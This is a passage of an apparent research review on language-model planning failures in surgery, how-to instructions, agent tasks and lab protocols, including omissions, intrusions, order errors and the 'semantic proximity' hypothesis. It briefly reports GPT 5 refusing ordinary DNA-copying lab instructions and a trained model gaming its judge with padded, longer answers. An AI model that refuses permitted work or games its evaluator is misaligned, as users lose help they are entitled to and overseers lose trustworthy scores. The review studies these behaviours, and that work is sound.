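5. So the models had followed closeness of meaning instead of procedural logic, in a planning space with too few constraints.

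### Whether perception was out of the way

Perception was certainly a problem in the basic task. The best model identified 39.4% of the steps, although it was given the phase and what the surgeon had already done. The two surgeons in the 2022 study by Lavanchy and colleagues agreed on the step for 82.5% of the running time. Recognition networks trained on the same collection reached about 73% in the 2024 study by Lavanchy and colleagues. The comparison is loose because those networks labelled individual frames after extensive training, but it shows that the videos contain much more information than the language models extracted.

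General models do poorly on surgical video in other studies too. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 models, including Lingshu 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on seven kinds of operation. The best model recognised the current phase 24.8% of the time, whereas always guessing the most frequent phase would have scored 29.9%. On the bypass videos, *Surg-R1* (2026) reports 29.01% for GPT-5.1 and 49.94% for a model built for surgery. Phases are hard to recognise partly because the same action can occur in several of them. For instance, a surgeon may close a stapler to form the pouch or to make a join.

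Telling the models the current step therefore made sense. The task still depended partly on perception, because what should come next can depend on details that the step's name leaves out. For example, "vertical stapling" in the prompt does not indicate whether the pouch is now separate from the rest of the stomach or needs another round of stapling. A cleaner test would have left out the video and described the relevant facts in the prompt.

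Perception is a much less likely cause of low scores for the next phase. Once a plan includes the leak test, the model doesn't need the video to put the clamp before the dye. The near-zero scores of most small models on this measure must have another cause, and the first premise is well supported here.

### What the low scores mean

The second premise is true of these models but weaker than it seems. Li and colleagues conclude that models without explicit constraints cannot produce stable, executable plans. But their program tested whether the plans followed the protocol, not whether anyone could execute them, and plans that break the protocol's rules can still work.

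The change between versions of the paper reflects this difficulty. In January 2026, Li and colleagues called a plan correct if it could satisfy the goal of its phase, and they tested this with expert rules. In the later version, they distinguish reaching the goal from following the protocol and say that the rules measure only the second. This description is better, but it weakens the diagnosis because a low score no longer shows that the plans failed to reach the goal.

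The instructions may also have lowered the scores. In the first two tasks, the prompt told the models to reason from what commonly follows in real operations and not to memorise or repeat a "reference structure", which they had never seen. When the models did receive the lists, the prompt forbade them to reproduce or directly reuse them and required a "varied yet valid sequence". These requirements conflict for some phases. The list for closing the Petersen space has only two steps, exposing the space and then closing it, and no other order makes sense. A model that avoids copying this list has to leave out a step, repeat one or add one that does not belong.

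It is also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. Li and colleagues generated all the plans with open models of modest size and used frontier models, the most capable ones available, only as judges. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models can plan well in other domains. Their finding is weak evidence about surgery, but it is a good reason not to treat 51.1% as a limit for language models in general.

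### Closeness of meaning or closeness in time

The third premise has the weakest support. Li and colleagues describe a handful of wrong steps and call them semantically plausible, but they did not measure how close in meaning the wrong steps were to the right ones. They could, for example, have had surgeons rate how well each wrong step fitted the topic of its phase, and compared those ratings with ratings of the steps the models left out.

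Comparing the examples with the standard order of the operation suggests another pattern. After preparation, the surgeon makes the pouch, divides the omentum, makes the upper join between pouch and bowel, tests it for leaks, divides the jejunum, closes the Petersen space, makes the lower join, and closes the gap in the mesentery, the membrane that holds the bowel. Cleaning and the removal of the instruments follow.

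| Phase of the plan | Intruding steps | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the omentum | measuring the biliary limb, opening the jejunum | the next phase |
| Upper join | exposing the Petersen space, opening the biliary limb | three and four phases later |
| Lower join | exposing and closing the gap in the mesentery | the next phase |
| Lower join, treated as the last phase | closing the gap in the mesentery, cleaning | the next two phases |

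The main example is in the first row. Li and colleagues do not state which phase its plan was for, but their wording suggests the omentum phase. If so, the plan is nearly right as surgery. In the standard order, the surgeon exposes the omentum, cuts it, finds the start of the jejunum, measures the biliary limb and opens the jejunum. The plan fails because it continues past the end of the phase, which has only two steps.

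In both of the last two rows, the models continued to the next step of the operation when they should have stopped. A model that has learned the usual order of a bypass, but not where this scheme ends each phase, would make these errors. Knowing that order would be a form of procedural knowledge, which the models supposedly neglected.

For the upper join, however, closeness in time is a poor explanation, because opening the biliary limb comes four phases later. Closeness in meaning fits better, since the step resembles opening the jejunum, which does belong to the upper join. Both involve cutting into the small bowel to attach it to something. The semantic explanation may well be right for some errors, but a few chosen examples cannot show how many. The two explanations are also hard to separate in surgery, because neighbouring steps tend to involve the same organs and serve related purposes.

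Omissions are even harder to attribute to meaning. Models left out the step of opening the biliary limb, which is obviously relevant to joining it to something else. If they chose steps by relevance alone, they should have picked this one among the first. They may have written a short, generic plan instead, which Li and colleagues also suggest for cases where the prompt was long.

### What the lists told the models

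The fourth premise is the best supported, since the lists improved both scores for every model in the table. But the lists also gave the models part of the answer, because they name the steps each phase allows and the rules reject any others. When Li and colleagues had models judge plans, they withheld the full rules, reasoning that judging would otherwise become merely executing rules. The same concern applies to the planning task, at least for the rules on content.

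In some cases the lists also supply an acceptable order. The list for the leak test gives retractor, tube, clamp, dye, visual assessment, stopping a bleed and rinsing, and a model that copied it word for word would satisfy every rule that Li and colleagues print for this phase. Copying would not work for making the pouch. The one ordering rule they print for that phase requires the surgeon to open the stomach before the vertical stapling, but the list puts the stapling first. Either the rule or the list may be a mistake, since the opening is supposed to be made in a finished pouch.

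However, the basic task already gave the model most of this order. Its menu of step names ran from S0 to S45, mostly in the standard sequence, with the tube, clamp, dye and assessment as S22 to S25. The lists added the boundaries between phases, but no dependencies or reasons, so the jump from 2.9% to 64.3% mainly shows how much a model gains from knowing which steps belong to which phase.

A model could hardly have worked out these boundaries from general surgical knowledge, because the scheme began as one hospital's practice. Ramesh, Dall'Alba and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Multi-Task Temporal Convolutional Networks for Joint Recognition of Surgical Phases and Steps*. They described it as the workflow of their own hospital in Strasbourg and noted that the field had no shared way of dividing up operations. An international panel of surgeons had discussed and approved the scheme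 in 2018, and Lavanchy and colleagues later adapted it for use elsewhere, marking some phases and steps as optional.

*Novel ways to explore surgical interventions in randomised controlled trials* divides the same operation differently, into six phases, and reports that two surgical centres performed them in different orders. Surgeons at one centre made the lower join before forming the pouch, while those at the other formed the pouch first and made the lower join last. A model told to reason from "what commonly follows in real operations" could follow either centre's order.

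Some of the boundaries are matters of convention. Freeing adhesions, bands of scar tissue that bind organs together, appears only in the list for the preparation phase, so a plan that frees them while dividing the omentum contains an intrusion. Stopping a bleed is missing from the list for closing the gap in the mesentery, although a surgeon would have to stop one in any phase. *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events* counted 34 mishaps during the mesentery closure in the 70 Strasbourg operations, and 83% of all mishaps in the collection were bleeds.

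The comparison with descriptions is less informative than its labels suggest. Li and colleagues treat the lists as structure and the descriptions as meaning, but the descriptions contain much of the procedural logic. For example, they include the facts that the dissection behind the stomach creates a tunnel for the stapler and that the clamp isolates the join. A reader can infer an order from such statements, but not from the fact that two steps belong to the same phase.

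Some of the descriptions were also wrong. In the prompts, the description of the step "suture of small bowel lesion" is about using a calibration device to get the size of the pouch right. Ramesh and colleagues still called this step "calibration" in the list they published in 2021, so it seems someone updated the name and kept the old description. The same thing apparently happened to two steps in making the pouch. The description of dissecting the fat pad concerns the crura of the diaphragm, and the description of dissecting the lesser curve concerns the angle of His, a different part of the stomach. These three errors can't account for all the failures of the description-only condition, but they make it a poor test of what meaning alone can contribute.

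The large models' results fit the simpler explanation well. Once these models had the lists, the descriptions raised their next-phase scores by up to 27 points, and Qwen 32B reached 89.2%. If attention to meaning caused the models' errors, more information about meaning should not have helped this much. The large models seem to have been able to use the reasons in the descriptions once they were told which steps were allowed.

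### How much of the diagnosis survives

The planning space was certainly under-constrained in the weak sense that the prompt in the second task left open many sequences that the rules forbid. The lists ruled many of them out. This is a fact about the prompt and the rules, and it does not show that the models preferred meaning to procedure, because a model with perfect surgical judgment but no knowledge of the Strasbourg scheme would have faced the same under-constrained space.

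The results do show that the smaller models lack ability. Even when given the lists, they failed to write an acceptable sequence for the next phase in 36% to 77% of cases, although they could choose the phase. LLaVA-NeXT-Video wrote an acceptable sequence in only 22.9% of cases. Missing boundaries cannot explain these failures. The ban on copying may explain some, but a competent planner could usually have satisfied it by adding or repeating a permitted step.

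For the large models, the remaining failures are fewer and more ambiguous. The best current-phase score with any added knowledge was 73.0%, so at least 27% of those plans broke a rule. Some may have been bound to fail because the surgeon had already broken a rule. Others may contain order errors, which would be the most direct evidence that a model neglects procedural logic. The published scores separate omissions, intrusions and order errors for the plans that models judged, but not for the plans they wrote. All the examples of faulty plans involve steps that are missing or out of place, and none shows a model putting the right steps of a phase in the wrong order.

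A robotics experiment gives better evidence that written procedural guidance can help, because the guidance was not also the scoring key. *SurgeCount* (2026) tested a system in which a prompted model directs a two-armed robot through counting surgical sponges. The robot completed the procedure in 12 of 20 trials with a full protocol in the prompt and in 5 of 20 with a minimal prompt, with the same skills and goal in both conditions. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but the robot also filled 47 of 60 positions in the required order with the full protocol and 29 with the minimal prompt, which is a statistically significant difference.

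The minimal prompt contained basic preconditions and instructions on order, but lacked two named strategies and detailed rules for checking each step and recovering from failures. Without these, the controlling model also misread the state of completed tasks in 10.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% under the full protocol. In the sponge task, at least, better procedural guidance therefore improved perception as well, apparently because the full protocol described what a successful step should look like. Li and colleagues, however, present perception and planning as separable sources of failure.

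## Missing, foreign and misordered steps in other procedures

The published examples of faulty surgical plans show omissions and intrusions but no order errors. Omissions are also common in how-to instructions, office work and laboratory protocols. Intrusions occur there too, though many of them result from an omission. Order errors are rare in the one benchmark below that counts them separately.

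### The three errors and their hard cases

A plan has an omission if it lacks a step that every valid plan contains in some form. Applied strictly, this definition makes most written instructions faulty. *How2Everything*, the collection by Chang and colleagues that contains the apartment sale, also has a recipe for a Bolivian pork stew. The recipe starts with heating oil in a large pot and never mentions turning on the stove. Any cook will do that anyway, but a kitchen robot may get stuck at the first step. Whether a gap counts as an error therefore depends on who or what will carry out the plan.

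Intrusions are harder to identify outside surgery, because everyday procedures seldom come with a list of permitted steps. The nearest equivalent is an extra step that spoils the result, but many extra steps do no harm. When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5 wrote instructions for stamping pictures in a Bible, both included a plastic sheet to keep ink off the neighbouring pages. In the original instructions, the sheet is only the backing that the stamp peels off. The models probably got its purpose wrong, but the step is harmless and may even help.

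The notation a ≺ b means that step a must come before step b. A plan contains an order error if a ≺ b for some pair of its steps but the plan puts b first. If neither a ≺ b nor b ≺ a holds, either order works. In the stew recipe, the potatoes and the corn cook in separate pans, so the cook can start with either.

Some faults fit two of these definitions. If a plan has the surgeon inject dye before clamping the bowel, moving the clamping step first repairs it, which makes the fault an order error. Adding a second injection after clamping also repairs it, which makes the fault an omission. Counts of each error therefore depend partly on how researchers classify such cases.

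### Enabling, protective and closing steps

The consequences of an omission also depend on the kind of step that is missing. An enabling step is one that a later step needs. If someone baking a cake doesn't turn the oven on, the cake stays raw. A protective step is needed for safety but not for progress, such as putting on oven gloves before taking the cake out. A closing step is needed after the goal is reached, such as turning the oven off.

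A validator can catch a missing enabling step because a later precondition or the goal itself fails. But if a plan for baking a cake leaves out putting on oven gloves or turning off the oven, every remaining step still runs and the cake still gets baked. Missing protective and closing steps are therefore usually latent failures, and a validator reports them only if its model of the task includes a rule about burns or a goal that the oven be off.

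People forget closing steps too. A reference procedure in *How2Everything* for maintaining a pedestrian turnstile starts with cutting off the power, a protective step, but none of its ten steps turns the power back on. If a model's plan also leaves the power off, comparing it with this reference won't reveal the error.

The 30-day wait in the apartment sale is harder to classify. The seller can sign early, and the wait protects the co-owners' chance to buy. But if an early sale is legally void, the wait is an enabling step. The classification depends on whether the goal is a signed document or a legally valid sale.

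### Procedures written from memory

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. To test such advice, they collected 980,000 tutorial web pages on 14 topics. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and an ordered list of steps from each suitable page. Filters removed very short and very long procedures, creative tasks, instructions for particular apps or websites, and lists whose steps could go in any order. GPT-4.1 also made the goals more specific and listed the materials each procedure uses. The result was 351,162 procedures, of which 7,000 became the test.

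A model in this test receives the goal, the materials and the exact number of steps, and writes one short sentence per step. The materials can reveal a step, and the number of steps sets the length of the plan, so the task is somewhat easier than answering an ordinary user.

A plan passes if a judge finds no critical failure, which can be an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or another serious deviation from the reference. The judge is a small open model trained on GPT 5's verdicts, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5% of examples.

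In the pilot rounds, many annotators either flagged every difference from the reference or overlooked obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Agreement between annotators was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training and a qualification test raised it to 0.59, but agreement on where the first failure occurred was still only 0.31.

GPT 5 passed 68.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. Open models with about 32 billion parameters passed 43% to 46%. Longer procedures were harder for all the models. For GPT 5, each further step multiplied the odds of passing by about 0.85, so five more steps cut the odds by more than half.

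Chang and colleagues also tested models at intermediate stages of their training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 learned what a list of instructions looks like long before it could write many that worked. About a tenth of the way through its main training, only 1.2% of its answers had the wrong number of steps, but just 17% of its plans passed. Of the finished model's plans, 42% passed.

The scores reflect refusals and uneven grading as well as planning. GPT 5 refused to give instructions for copying a ring of DNA in the laboratory, which counted as a critical failure. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed because its instructions called for an "optimized" heating program without giving temperatures. Claude Opus 4.5 passed, although its instruction to use "appropriate cycling conditions" was just as vague.

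Most of the failures that Chang and colleagues describe are missing actions, missing times or quantities, wrong values, unsafe or impossible actions, and contradictions between steps. They do not count how often each occurs or treat order errors as a separate type. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) likewise reports that leading models often write incomplete or inconsistent laboratory protocols.

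Chang and colleagues trained three small models on the measure using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Pass rates rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, or by 7 to 11 points when GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers. Training the models to imitate the reference procedures worked less well, and it lowered the scores of all three instruction-tuned models tested.

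The measure is also easy to exploit with longer answers. When Chang and colleagues left out a reward for keeping to the reference length, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.0%, nearly GPT 5's score, with answers 1.5 times as long as the references. Some of the extra words may have supplied missing details, but the judge also tended to favor longer answers that added nothing.

### Plans that end too early

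An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested 12 models on 4,209 planning tasks for agents. In some tasks the model wrote a complete plan before acting. In others it saw the actions taken so far and their results, and chose the next one to three actions. A language model graded the plans and assigned errors to six classes:

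- misunderstanding the goal
- leaving required subtasks undone, or stopping before the task is finished
- breaking a stated constraint
- faulty logic, which includes missing prerequisites and impossible orders
- misusing a tool
- making up facts or results

The table gives percentages for seven of the models. A plan can contain several errors.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Subtasks undone | Constraint broken | Faulty logic | Next actions correct | Stops early | Faulty logic |
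|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 77.4 | 0.8 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 6.5 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 80.1 | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 4.5 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 77.3 | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 31.9 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 66.6 | 4.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | 17.0 | 48.2 | 28.5 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 33.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 2.7 | 31.3 |
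| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 38.8 | 2.0 | 44.3 |

Incomplete plans come mainly from the weaker models. InternVL3.5-30B left subtasks undone in almost half of its whole plans, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5. The strongest models more often broke a constraint, such as an instruction in the prompt.

Models rarely stopped early when choosing only the next actions. This is partly a matter of definition, since a model that names only one to three actions has little opportunity to leave out a whole subtask. Faulty logic was the most common error in this setting for all seven models. That class combines missing prerequisites with bad ordering, so its figures don't show how many plans had the right steps in the wrong order.

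Sun and colleagues also tested something close to intrusion by adding irrelevant tools whose descriptions resembled those of the useful ones. GPT-5 used the irrelevant tools more often than any other model, and its share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it chose only the next action or actions, its score fell less, from 85.3% to 78.7%. InternVL3.5-38B also used the irrelevant tools often, but its score on whole plans stayed at about 25%. Some of these extra steps may have been harmless, or may have occurred in plans that would have failed anyway.

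In another test, Sun and colleagues removed a tool that the task required, so the correct response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused in 75% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% and Qwen3VL-30B in 2%. In most of the other cases, the models attempted a plan even though a necessary step was impossible.

Weaker models can correct many faulty plans when a critic comments on them. The share of correct plans by InternVL3.5-241B rose from 22% to 60% when the critic used the list of error classes, and to 43% when it did not. As with the judges of clinical notes, knowing what to look for seems to help.

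### Skipped checks

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) gave agents manuals like those companies write for staff on handling a purchase or a complaint, and recorded which tools the agents called. The 285 tasks cover six areas, including office purchasing, airline cabin safety and online retail. GPT 5.4 turned the manuals into explicit checks, such as whether an agent made a required call, avoided a forbidden one or made two calls in the right order. A solver compared these checks with a separately generated model of the same rules, and the researchers inspected the tasks that passed.

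Six models, all fairly small or inexpensive, failed 10,895 checks in total.

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| An ordering rule failed because one of its calls was missing | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several acceptable options occurred | 1% |

Even among failures of ordering rules, nearly nine in ten were due to a missing call. The share of true omissions is probably lower than the table's figures, because a call with the wrong details also counted as missing. For example, a purchase order for the wrong item would fail the same check as no purchase order.

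Agents most often missed lookup calls, such as checking the inventory or reading an order's details. In the terms above, these are mostly protective steps, since an agent can place an order without checking the stock. Many forbidden calls followed directly from a skipped lookup. In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange an item, but the order was no longer open to changes. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups and changed nothing. In all five attempts, two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to change it. They failed the checks for the missing lookups and the check against the forbidden change, so one mistake appeared in the table as both an omission and an intrusion.

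*One Step at a Time* (2026) describes results from a larger collection, SOP-Bench, with more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for businesses. The best success rates ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the field. Newer models did not always do better. With the same type of agent, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. *One Step at a Time* starts from the hypothesis that the main difficulty is how specific the instructions are, not how complex the procedure is. Anand and colleagues describe the skipped lookups as steps the manuals require, which fits this hypothesis less well than if the manuals had left them implicit.

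### What a step needs and what it changes

A planner that isn't copying a procedure has to know each step's preconditions and effects to avoid leaving steps out or putting them in the wrong order. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge with 1,200 questions about videos, many of them filmed from a first-person view. Their benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, also covers how steps depend on one another and how to recover from failures. In one example, someone takes the lid off a container and later washes the container. A good answer explains that removing the lid lets the sponge and water reach the inside.

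GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04 out of 100 overall, and experts from the project team scored 86.97. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 46.3% of four-option multiple-choice questions about preconditions and 39.7% of those about effects, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 40.2 on written explanations of how one step enables another.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models handle preconditions better than effects, but the evidence for this is weak for GPT-6 Astra. The effects score includes a task about how a person is handling an object in a single image, on which the model scored 35%. On the two tasks that are actually about the results of an action, it averaged 42%, about four points below its preconditions score. With 100 questions per task, that gap could easily be due to chance.

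Lu and colleagues also conclude that even leading models imitate familiar sequences instead of reasoning about causes, but their controls suggest that the models may have misread the videos. Three models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions without the videos, so the answers depend heavily on what the models can make out in the pictures. They did not test the models with an accurate written description of each scene. In the PlanBench experiment by Ramani and colleagues, where the facts were in writing, GPT-5 judged more than 99% of plans correctly. Causal-Plan-Bench therefore shows that models are bad at working out preconditions and effects from video, which matters for robots, but it does not show that they ignore dependencies they have been told about.

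In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced one fault into each of a set of published biology protocols. In 500 of them, they deleted a step that a later one relied on, such as stopping a chemical reaction before washing the cells. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the type of fault in 79.6% of these protocols, but its repairs scored only 39.0 out of 100, with half credit for partial repairs. Claude Opus 5's results were almost the same.

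The 79.6% may overstate how well GPT-5.6 Sol spots omissions. Each protocol had one of four types of fault, and the model correctly identified vague instructions and contradictions between steps less than half the time. A model that answered "missing step" whenever it was unsure would produce a similar pattern.

On repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.3 for contradictions, where the correct quantity or material often appears elsewhere in the protocol. It scored lower on deleted steps, which it had to supply from its own knowledge, and lowest, at 26.8, where the researchers had replaced an exact instruction with something like "an appropriate amount". The need for recall doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because the model scored 52.6 on wrong temperatures and reagents, which it also had to correct from memory. Deleted steps may be harder to repair because, unlike a wrong value, they leave nothing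 in the protocol to show where the problem is.

Li, Zhou and colleagues then gave notes distilled from 400 other damaged protocols to their own system. It now recognised 93.8% of the deletions, but its repair score for them rose only from 39.1 to 44.4, so detecting that a step is missing is evidently much easier than identifying which one.

Adapting a correct protocol to a new experiment is also difficult, because changing one step can require changes to later ones. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 such tasks, built from changes that scientists made during real work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

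### Procedures given and procedures recalled

Models leave out steps both when they must recall a procedure and when they are given it in writing. In *How2Everything*, missing actions and details are among the main failures. In *MANTRA*, missing calls account for most failed checks even though the agents had the manual, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only cause of omissions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Anand and colleagues tested weaker models. A direct comparison would give the same model the same task with and without the written procedure.

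Reading a procedure during training also helps a model much less than having it in the prompt. Chang and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B further on a set of web pages and varied how often each page appeared. After ten appearances, the model could predict the pages' text almost perfectly, but it succeeded on only 16.5% of the procedures from those pages, compared with 14.0% of procedures from pages not in that set. A 32-billion-parameter version gained at most six points. By contrast, putting the lists of permitted steps into the prompt raised some surgical scores by more than 50 points.

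Intrusions depend more on which options the model is given. The surgical lists made them less common, and irrelevant tools made GPT-5's plans worse. As the retail exchange shows, a manual can prevent an intrusion only if the agent also performs the check that would reveal it.

The low rate of order errors in *MANTRA* is fairly trustworthy because a program did the checking. A language model did the grading in the studies by Chang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, and such graders can miss order errors, as the surgical judges did. But the rate in *MANTRA* may be low only because manuals usually list their steps in a workable order that an agent can follow. The surgical models had a similar advantage from the menu of step names, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not when Rahmani and colleagues had it reorder shuffled steps.

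## Why models follow the meaning of words

Omissions, intrusions and order errors could all occur because models choose steps by what the steps' names mean and pay little attention to what the steps require. Li and colleagues attribute the faulty surgical plans to this kind of "semantic proximity", but their experiment could not rule out that the models simply did not know the protocol. Classical planning allows a cleaner test because researchers can change every name in a task without changing the task itself.

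### Help, dependence and substitution

The statement that models follow the meaning of words can be a weak claim or a strong one, and each version needs different evidence.

- **Meaning helps.** A model plans better when an action is called "pick up" than when it is called "xq7". To show this, researchers need two versions of a task that differ only in the names, and a model that finds more valid plans, or finds them with less effort, in the version with familiar names.
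- **Meaning is necessary.** A model cannot plan without familiar names. For this, its success has to fall to nearly zero in the version with meaningless names, on tasks that it otherwise solves.
- **Meaning replaces checking.** A model takes whatever step fits the topic and does not check the preconditions. Here the success rate is not enough. The errors themselves have to follow the words, so that the model takes steps whose names suit the situation even though it knows a rule that forbids them.

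A lower success rate doesn't establish the last claim, because unfamiliar names also make checking harder. A bookkeeper who works with account numbers instead of account names will make more mistakes, even if she checks every sum.

### Where a preference for meaning could come from

The usual explanation starts with training. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the basic training of a language model adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

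Σ log p_θ(x_k | x_1, …, x_{k−1}),

summed over every token x_k of every training text. Training therefore rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever the author wrote next. If surgeons' reports often mention suction soon after dye, suction becomes a likely continuation, whether or not it makes sense in the case at hand. Usually it does make sense, since most authors describe procedures that work. The trouble comes when the likely step and the correct step differ. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be sensitive to the probability of an answer even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as forming an acronym from a list of words.

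The formula describes how developers train language models, but its effect on plans is an inference. It also doesn't cover the further training that reasoning models now get, which rewards correct answers.

The closest test of this link comes from logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models 1,280 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Some valid arguments had absurd conclusions, such as "All canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B tended to confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion, as people do. It accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but rejected 39% of those with a false one. It also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, compared with 2%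 of those with false ones.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues then measured how a model's internal activity differs between statements it classifies as true and statements it classifies as false. When they added that difference to the model's activity while it was assessing whether an argument was valid, many of its answers changed. The model's representations of "true" and "follows from the premises" overlap, and interfering with one affects the other.

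This is experimental evidence that plausibility can distort a judgment of validity, but it does not show that training on likely text causes the distortion. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that it does, because the valid arguments in most texts also have true premises, so training data may contain few valid arguments with false ones. When the models reasoned step by step, the bias nearly disappeared, although the two representations overlapped as much as before. Judging a three-line argument is also a different task from writing a plan.

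Another proposed cause is that written instructions leave out what their readers already know. Linguists call the general phenomenon reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but rarely write about. *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding* (2022) notes that manuals sometimes omit the conditions for an action. The stew recipe that never mentions turning on the stove is an example, and a model trained on such recipes would probably omit that step too.

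Researchers have examined this link in models that process images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) used theories of communication to predict which kinds of information people omit from image captions, and confirmed that public caption collections lack them. It found that models trained on those collections reason poorly about the same kinds of information. The evidence for plans is thinner. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of kitchen plans, reports that models tend to leave out washing dirty eggshells before cracking them, a safety step that recipes rarely mention. This suggests that models may omit the step because recipes do, but a proper test would train two copies of a model on the same recipes, with the washing step added to one set.

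Reporting bias can explain only some omissions. It would not make a model put steps in the wrong order, and it does not explain why the surgical models left out opening the biliary limb, a step that a written account of the operation would almost certainly include.

### Early steps and later ones

A model generates each new token based partly on its own earlier output, so a poor first step might lead to more poor steps. For instance, if a plan for dividing the omentum starts with a step from the next phase, more steps from that phase become likely continuations.

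*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They scored only the newest addition, so a wrong total inherited from an earlier turn did not count against the model. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

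In Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, the early mistakes wear off. Their theory is that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the kind of text a model itself produces, which leaves the model unsure what the prompt calls for. In their notation, the model weighs possible responses s to a prompt I in a domain φ according to

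P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) · P(s | φ).

The last factor is how common the response is in that domain, regardless of the prompt. This factor dominates while uncertainty about the prompt is high, so the output is at first typical of the domain rather than right for the request. As the model generates more text, the uncertainty shrinks and the output comes to fit the prompt.

Yan and colleagues tested the theory on lists of numbers with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average. When the true average was 10, the first number Llama added averaged about −2, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When the researchers replaced the original 64 numbers with 64 that Llama had generated, the first number it added averaged 9.4. With Qwen, this replacement made no statistically significant difference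 at any of the seven averages tested.

In their other experiment, the models wrote long lists of guesses at people's heights. The researchers used the model's internal activity to predict the guess three places ahead, and their predictions became much more accurate as the list grew. They interpret this as the model settling on a plan. But the lists may have become easier to predict because they became repetitive, as text often does when a model always chooses the most probable next token, as these models did.

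Neither study involved procedures, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test free text. The findings would still matter more for a plan than for a list of numbers, where a bad first number does not affect the second. A surgeon who opens the bowel too early cannot undo that step, however sensible the rest of the plan is.

### The renaming test

Blocksworld has only four actions, so it is a simple example of how a renaming test works. The last column of the table lists an arbitrary new name for each action.

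| Action | What it requires | What it changes | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | attack x |
| put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | forgive x |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y and clear, y is no longer clear, the hand is empty | feed x to y |
| unstack x from y | x is on y and clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | summon x from y |

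The facts get new names too. Suppose "clear" becomes "loyal", "on the table" becomes "northern", "the hand is empty" becomes "peace holds" and "the hand holds x" becomes "x suffers". Under the renamed rule for picking up a block, attacking x requires that x is loyal and northern and that peace holds, and afterwards x suffers.

Suppose a red block starts on top of a blue one and the goal is the reverse. The original plan is to unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up blue and stack blue on red. Most people could write this without reading the rules. With the actions renamed, the plan is to summon red from blue, forgive red, attack blue and feed blue to red. Nobody could guess this version, but anyone could find it by patiently applying the rules.

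The renamed task is the same task in the mathematical sense. Let f be the renaming, which gives every action and fact its own new name. The new transition function γ′ satisfies

γ′(f(s), f(a)) = f(γ(s, a)),

and the left side has a value exactly when the right side does. Applying this once for each step shows that ⟨f(a₁), …, f(a_T)⟩ is valid in the renamed task if and only if ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ is valid in the original.

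Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner because the planner never uses what a name means. To check whether the facts an action requires currently hold, it only needs to test whether names are identical. It matches "clear" with "clear" in the original version and "loyal" with "loyal" in the renamed one, so the search proceeds the same way.

### Names without meaning

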